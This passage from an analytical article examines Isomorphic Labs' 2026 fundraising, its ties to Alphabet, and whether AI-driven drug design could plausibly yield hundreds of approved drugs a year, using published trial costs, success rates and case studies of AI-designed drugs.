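Hassabis also gained more time for the company. In August he handed the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, and became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). He kept his job at Isomorphic, which is now the only one of the two companies he manages directly, though some coverage in November still described him as running both. In the same announcement, he told staff that he would be "leaning into" his role at Isomorphic and that the company was making "extremely rapid and promising progress", but he gave no examples of that progress.

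Between the May and November rounds, Isomorphic also joined the Biohub project and presumably negotiated most of the Merck deal. In September it published Jaderberg's article about the engine, although some of the research in the article may predate the May round.

In May BioSpace noted that Isomorphic had yet to disclose a molecule from its pipeline, and that was still true in November. Six months is too short for this to count heavily against the company, or for the money raised in May to have produced much of the progress reported in November. The $600 million raised in 2025 and Alphabet's earlier funding probably paid for most of the work behind that progress.

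### Why raise again after six months?

Isomorphic did not explain why it raised more money in November or why the May money was not enough. Hassabis said in the release that the round "enables us to accelerate our progress", and his remarks to Bloomberg, as Dina reported them, were similar.

Isomorphic almost certainly still had most of its Series B money when it announced the Series C 189 days later. Its likely headcount suggests that it loses £200 million to £300 million a year. At that rate, it would have used about £100 million to £155 million between the two announcements, less than a tenth of the £1.6 billion that the Series B was worth in pounds. Even at ten times the estimated 2024 rate of loss, it would have used less than a quarter. The group's costs outside Britain would have to be enormous to change this conclusion.

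A likelier reason is that investors were offering money on good terms. The Series B was already the second-largest biotech round ever, according to BioSpace, behind the $3 billion that Altos Labs raised in 2022. The Series C beat that record by $2 billion and was still oversubscribed. BioSpace also reported that biotech investors had been growing more cautious and moving towards later-stage drugs, though Isomorphic seemed to be exempt. A commentator told the outlet that such rounds "give tech capital a place to go in biotech". Such enthusiasm can fade quickly, so a company has good reason to take the money while it is available.

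Another possible reason is that the first trial is approaching. A good result would probably raise the price of Isomorphic's shares and a bad one would lower it. Suppose the company could sell $5 billion of shares now at a valuation of $50 billion, giving up 10% of itself. If it waited, a success might lift the valuation to $80 billion, and it would give up 6.25% to raise the same amount. A failure might cut the valuation to $25 billion, and it would give up 20%. These two later valuations are invented. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the company would give up about 13% on average by waiting, and it would also risk finding no investors after a failure. A company that was very confident in its first drug might still prefer to wait.

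Competitors were also raising money. Dina reported that Chai Discovery, an AI drug company backed by OpenAI, raised $400 million in July. OpenAI also released a life sciences model this year. Isomorphic has far more money than Chai, so this competition alone would hardly require another $5 billion. Competition could matter more in recruiting, because machine-learning researchers can choose between drug companies and the large AI laboratories.

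The search for investors also went differently. In May, Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic had deliberately returned to a backer it knew because of the time and discretion his work demands. "We didn't want to spend months road-showing," he said, as Quartz reported, meaning presenting the company to one possible investor after another. The familiar backer was Thrive, which had led the first outside round. The talks were already "advanced" when Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026) revealed them, four days before the announcement. Even so, four of the seven investors Isomorphic named were new, and Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) stressed the arrival of state-backed funds.

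Two newcomers led the autumn round, and they would have needed time to examine the company. Deutscher reported on 8 October that the talks were at an early stage, and Isomorphic announced the result 40 days later. The dates of news reports don't show when the talks began, but the public timetable was much shorter than the "months" Hassabis wanted to avoid. Neither the November release nor Dina's account of the Bloomberg interview contains a new remark from him on the subject. Strong demand would have made a long roadshow unnecessary anyway.

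### A possible separation from Alphabet

Isomorphic has been a separate company from DeepMind since the start. *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn* (Pratty, 2026) summarises the reasons that Colin Murdoch, Isomorphic's former president, gave Sifted in 2025. Designing drugs requires chemists, biologists and pharmacologists, and DeepMind had no career ladder for them. A separate company could also have a clearer mission and its own culture. None of these reasons required Isomorphic to leave Alphabet.

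Leaving Alphabet altogether would be a much bigger step. When Bloomberg raised the possibility in May, Hassabis said, "That's definitely one of the options," according to Quartz. He did not say when or how a separation might happen. Alphabet could, for example, sell its shares in Isomorphic to other investors or distribute them to its own shareholders. A stock exchange listing that kept Alphabet as majority owner would be only a partial separation.

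Neither the November release nor Dina's account of what Hassabis told Bloomberg includes a new statement on this. Events since May give mixed evidence. Hassabis now has more time for Isomorphic, but he has also taken a senior post at Alphabet. The Series C brought in more outside shareholders, but Alphabet also invested again. Because Isomorphic disclosed neither Alphabet's share of the round nor its stake in the company, it is impossible to tell how much the parent's ownership fell, if at all.

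The new investors may matter more in the long run. Venture capital firms usually have to return money to their backers within about ten years, so they need a way to sell their shares, most often through a stock market listing or a sale of the company. That gives Greenoaks, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz a reason to favour an eventual listing, though Alphabet could keep control even if they sold their shares in one. Isomorphic gets much of its computing power through Alphabet, so after a full separation it would need a contract with Google or another supplier to replace that arrangement.

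## Could the money yield "hundreds of drugs a year"?

The $5 billion could not yield hundreds of approved medicines a year. At published costs and success rates, it would pay for enough trials to produce between two and 16 approvals in total, while "hundreds" means at least 200 every year. Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic is trying to build "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year", as Dina reported, but "do" could mean designing molecules, starting trials of them or getting them approved. Since he was describing a platform, he most likely meant the number of drugs the company's technology could design and move towards trials.

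### Designs and candidates

Designing molecules for 200 targets a year is probably already possible. In Jaderberg's Target D example, an AI agent searched for two to four days. At four days a search, three agents running all year would cover about 270 targets. But they would produce only starting points, and somebody would still have to find 200 new targets worth drugging every year. Isomorphic has a little over 20 programmes after five years.

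Starting Phase 1 trials of 200 new candidates a year would be much harder, but the world could accommodate that many. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) counts 4,364 industry trials of all phases that finished in 2025, so 200 more would be an increase of less than 5%. It would be extraordinary for a single company, because even the largest drugmakers usually take at most a few dozen new molecules into trials in a year.

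### How many candidates would 200 approvals take?

The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025 (*Novel Drug Approvals for 2025*) and another 40 in 2026 by 11 September (*Novel Drug Approvals for 2026*, 2026). The record is 59, set in 2018 (Hume, *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far*, 2026). To reach even 200 approvals a year, Isomorphic would need to win more than three times as many as all companies together won in 2018.

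Worldwide totals are higher but still short of hundreds a year. Companies launched 79 new active substances in 2025, 30 of them only in China, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), which forecasts 70 to 80 a year over the next five years. A broader count in Clinical Leader's *Pharma R&D Annual Review Supplement* gives 105 for the record year.

Most drug candidates fail before approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023: 47% in Phase 1, 28% in Phase 2, 55% in Phase 3 and 92% at the regulator's final review. Multiplying these rates gives a candidate entering Phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval. At that rate, a company would have to start trials of about 3,000 candidates each year to get 200 approved. Around 1,400 would reach Phase 2 and almost 400 would reach Phase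 3.

The table shows how the number would fall if candidates failed less often. Only the first row is an observed average. The other rows are assumptions, although AI-enabled drugs at small companies have recently succeeded in Phase 1 at the 75% rate used in the second and third rows.

| Assumed success rates | Chance of approval from Phase 1 | Candidates needed each year for 200 approvals |
|---|---|---|
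| 2014–2023 average | 6.7% | 3,000 |
| Phase 1 rises to 75%, the rest unchanged | 10.6% | 1,900 |
| Phase 1 rises to 75% and Phase 2 doubles to 56% | 21% | 940 |
| 90%, 70%, 80% and 95% at the four stages | 48% | 420 |

The starting success rate is uncertain. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry benchmark of 10% from earlier analyses, which would mean 2,000 candidates a year. Even in the last row, where nearly half of all candidates succeed, one company would have to start more than 400 a year.

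Trials also take a long time. The median drug that finished clinical development in 2025 had taken 10 years, according to IQVIA (2026), up from 8.9 years for those that finished in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). In an older industry study of drugs in development between 2011 and 2020, Phase 1 took an average of 2.3 years, Phase 2 took 3.6, Phase 3 took 3.3 and the final review took 1.3.

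Slow trials would delay the first year with 200 approvals, but they would not limit how many drugs could be approved each year after that, just as a university can award thousands of degrees a year even if each takes four years. The tighter limits are money, patients and good targets. For example, if each Phase 3 programme needed 1,000 patients, starting 400 programmes a year would require 400,000 new volunteers annually.

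### How far would $5 billion go?

Published estimates of what trials cost differ widely. The figures in *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* imply that companies spent about $55 million per drug on Phase 1, $100 million on Phase 2 and $300 million on Phase 3, in 2018 dollars. For drugs that treat common diseases, *Estimating the clinical cost of drug development for orphan versus non-orphan drugs* gives much lower figures of $2.6 million, $9.9 million and $102.7 million, in 2013 dollars. The higher figures probably include several trials per phase and more of the work surrounding them.

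| Stage | Programmes that $5 billion would cover at the higher estimate | At the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 91 | 1,900 |
| Phase 2 | 50 | 500 |
| Phase 3 | 17 | 49 |

Each row assumes that Isomorphic spends the whole $5 billion on that phase and nothing on design, staff or computing. Neither column adjusts for inflation, so the actual numbers would be lower. Phase 3 is especially hard to price. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* found estimates from $19 million to $200 million for a single trial, and regulators usually want two successful trials.

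At the higher estimate, Phase 1 trials for the goal of starting 200 candidates a year would cost $11 billion a year, and the Series C would run out in less than six months. At the lower estimate, the trials would cost $520 million a year, and the Series C would last almost ten years. The company would also have to pay for toxicology and manufacturing before each trial.

Taking drugs to approval costs far more, because the total includes trials of candidates that fail. At the higher estimate and the 2014–2023 success rates, each candidate that enters Phase 1 costs about $140 million on average: $55 million for Phase 1, a 47% chance of spending $100 million on Phase 2, and a 13% chance of spending $300 million on Phase 3. The Series C would pay for about 35 candidates, two of which would probably be approved. At the lower estimate, it would pay for about 240, 16 of which would probably be approved.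 With the better success rates in the third row of the first table, the range rises to between four and 20 approvals.

Other estimates give similar answers. A US health department study put the cost of an approved drug, including failures, at $515.8 million in 2018 dollars, according to IntuitionLabs' *What It Actually Costs to Bring a Drug to Market* (2026). At that price, $5 billion would pay for about ten drugs. Deloitte puts the average cost from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion in 2025, so the same money would pay for fewer than two.

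Two hundred approvals a year would cost about $50 billion annually, even with the lower trial costs and the better success rates. That is ten times the Series C and more than four times what Eli Lilly spent on research and development in 2024. With the higher costs and current success rates, the cost would exceed $400 billion a year.

Isomorphic would not have to pay for all of this itself. If it paid for Phase 1 and partners paid for everything afterwards, $5 billion would cover 91 candidates at the higher estimate, and about six would win approval. The partners would need the money and staff to run the later trials, and they would keep most of the profit. Sales of the first successful drugs could also pay for later ones. The Series C only has to fund the company until then, so the fact that it cannot cover the full cost is not a fair objection to Hassabis's aim.

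### How have AI-designed drugs fared in people?

The best evidence that AI can produce a useful medicine from scratch is rentosertib, a drug from the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

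Xu and colleagues reported the Phase 2a trial in Nature Medicine in June 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one side effect or other medical problem during treatment, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

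The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which normally declines as the disease advances. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo. This is encouraging, but the groups were very small. Based on a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the true difference could be anywhere from about −11 to +249 millilitres, so the observed difference could be due to chance.

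Insilico dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The company first tested the drug in people in November 2021, so even on that schedule approval would come eight or nine years after the first human dose, only slightly less than the industry median.

A more advanced drug is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis that the Japanese drugmaker Takeda bought for $4 billion upfront. The FDA should decide whether to approve it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a trial against Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that acts on the same protein, TYK2, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for Sotyktu. Gardner (2026) wrote in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops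 Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that the result supported Takeda's long-held belief that its drug was better. The result is also a good example of what better design can do, because Bristol had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps patients, and a better molecule helped more of them.

Other programmes have failed. BenevolentAI used its software to choose the target of BEN-2293, an eczema ointment. In April 2023 it announced that the ointment was safe but no better than a placebo at reducing itching or inflammation. Recursion, which merged with Exscientia, used AI analysis of cell images to pick an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for a rare disease of blood vessels in the brain. It dropped the drug in May 2025 because longer follow-up had not confirmed early signs of benefit.

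### What counts as AI-designed?

Individual cases like these can support almost any view, so a comparison across many programmes is more useful. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes one for small drug companies. Over the most recent three years, 75% of their AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase 1, substantially more than similar programmes without AI. The two groups had similar success rates in Phase 2, and too few programmes had completed Phase 3 to compare.

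The label "AI-enabled" covers several uses of AI. Most of the programmes in that comparison used it to design a molecule for a known target. A smaller group used it to find the target, a few, including rentosertib, used it for both, and some used it to decide which disease or patients a drug should treat. REC-994's developers used AI to choose the disease but not to design the molecule.

Zasocitinib is harder to classify. The American biotech Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with software from Schrödinger, which makes the FEP+ physics simulations. Some people count it as AI-designed because machine learning helped with the search, while others would call the design physics-based. Pharmaphorum's article on the FDA review does not mention AI.

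Whether regulators have approved an AI drug also depends on the definition. Bloomberg said in November that they had not, which is right if AI must have designed the molecule. But in 2020 BenevolentAI's software identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug that conventional chemists had discovered and Lilly already sold, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The FDA approved it for that use in 2022, so it counts if AI only has to find a new use for a drug.

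The FDA's yearly lists give each drug's name, ingredient, approval date and use, but not how it was designed, so no official count will settle how many drugs are AI-designed. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, some outlets will probably call it the first AI-designed medicine and others will disagree. Claims of failure are just as loose. Asianet Newsable wrote in May 2026 that no AI-designed drug had "yet passed a clinical trial", although rentosertib had met the safety goal of its Phase 2a trial a year earlier.

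A broad definition would make it easier for Isomorphic to claim "hundreds of drugs a year". The company could count any partner's drug developed partly with its engine, even if the partner's own chemists largely designed it.

### Could AI change the arithmetic?

Optimists can point first to the Phase 1 results. Many drugs fail in Phase 1 because they are toxic, or because the body absorbs them badly or clears them too fast. Better design should help, because these are properties of the molecule, and the 75% success rate is some evidence that it does. Roland warns that the group of programmes was small. If there were 40, for example, chance alone could move the figure by about 13 percentage points in either direction. The rate also has a precedent, since Norstella reports that more than 75% of all drugs passed Phase 1 in 2006–08, before the overall rate fell below 40%.

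Moving beyond small molecules might help too. Between 2011 and 2020, biologics had a 9.1% chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval, compared with 5.7% for conventional small molecules, according to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*. At the higher rate, 200 approvals would take about 2,200 candidates instead of 3,500. Isomorphic would benefit this much only if its biologics succeeded as often as those of companies with decades of experience making them.

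Hassabis stresses faster design most. In May he told Bloomberg that within a couple of years he would like to see drug discovery take "a matter of months, instead of years", as Asianet Newsable reported. Suppose discovery now takes six years, the average that Isomorphic gave the British parliamentary inquiry, and AI cuts that to six months. With ten years of trials, the total would fall from 16 years to 10.5, or by about a third. Patients would benefit greatly, and the same number of chemists could work on many more drugs a year, but each drug would be no more likely to succeed.

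The main argument against the aim is that drugs fail most often in Phase 2, where researchers often discover that they chose the wrong target. BEN-2293, for example, was safe, but blocking its target did not relieve eczema. AI-enabled drugs have so far done no better than others at this stage. If they continue to fail there at the usual rate, even perfect Phase 1 results would raise the overall chance of approval only to about 14%, and a company would need to start trials of about 1,400 candidates a year to win 200 approvals.

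But that record may be out of date, because drugs now finishing Phase 2 mostly come from AI tools that are several years old. Isomorphic also hopes to choose better targets by using its planned biology models and human genetic data. Drugs for genetically supported targets have done much better in trials, so doubling the Phase 2 success rate is plausible, though nobody has yet done it with AI.

Trials will be harder to speed up. A better model would not have let Takeda measure skin clearance at week 16 any sooner, and a trial of whether a drug extends life must follow patients long enough to tell. Software can do more to shorten the gaps between trials. The IQVIA Institute found that the average gap grew by three months in 2025. Slow enrolment also delays many drugs.

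The market also limits how many drugs can succeed. Bristol expected Sotyktu to become a blockbuster, which usually means sales of at least $1 billion a year, but it brought in only $291 million in 2025, pharmaphorum reported. Companies drop many drugs because a competitor's is better or reached the market first. If Isomorphic and its rivals all produced hundreds of candidates a year for the best-understood targets, more would be dropped for those reasons.

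People in the industry disagree about how quickly AI will overcome these limits. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, promises AI-driven cures within a decade, while Pfizer's research chief, Chris Boshoff, describes AI as spreading quietly through drug development, according to Newsroom America's December summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Both have commercial reasons for their views. Anthropic sells AI to drug companies and has begun developing drugs itself, and Pfizer would have to compete with any newcomer that made its methods obsolete.

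Ray Dogum, chief editor of the trade publication Drug Discovery Online, is more sceptical. He wrote in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* in November that AI curing most diseases within ten years is "just not going to happen", because researchers still do not understand enough biology. He gives no data for this, and curing most diseases is different from winning 200 approvals a year, since a drug can be approved for slowing a disease or easing its symptoms. But the Phase 2 results so far support his point about biology. Proof from Isomorphic could also take ten years, because a drug that enters Phase 1 in 2027 would finish development in 2037 at the current median pace.
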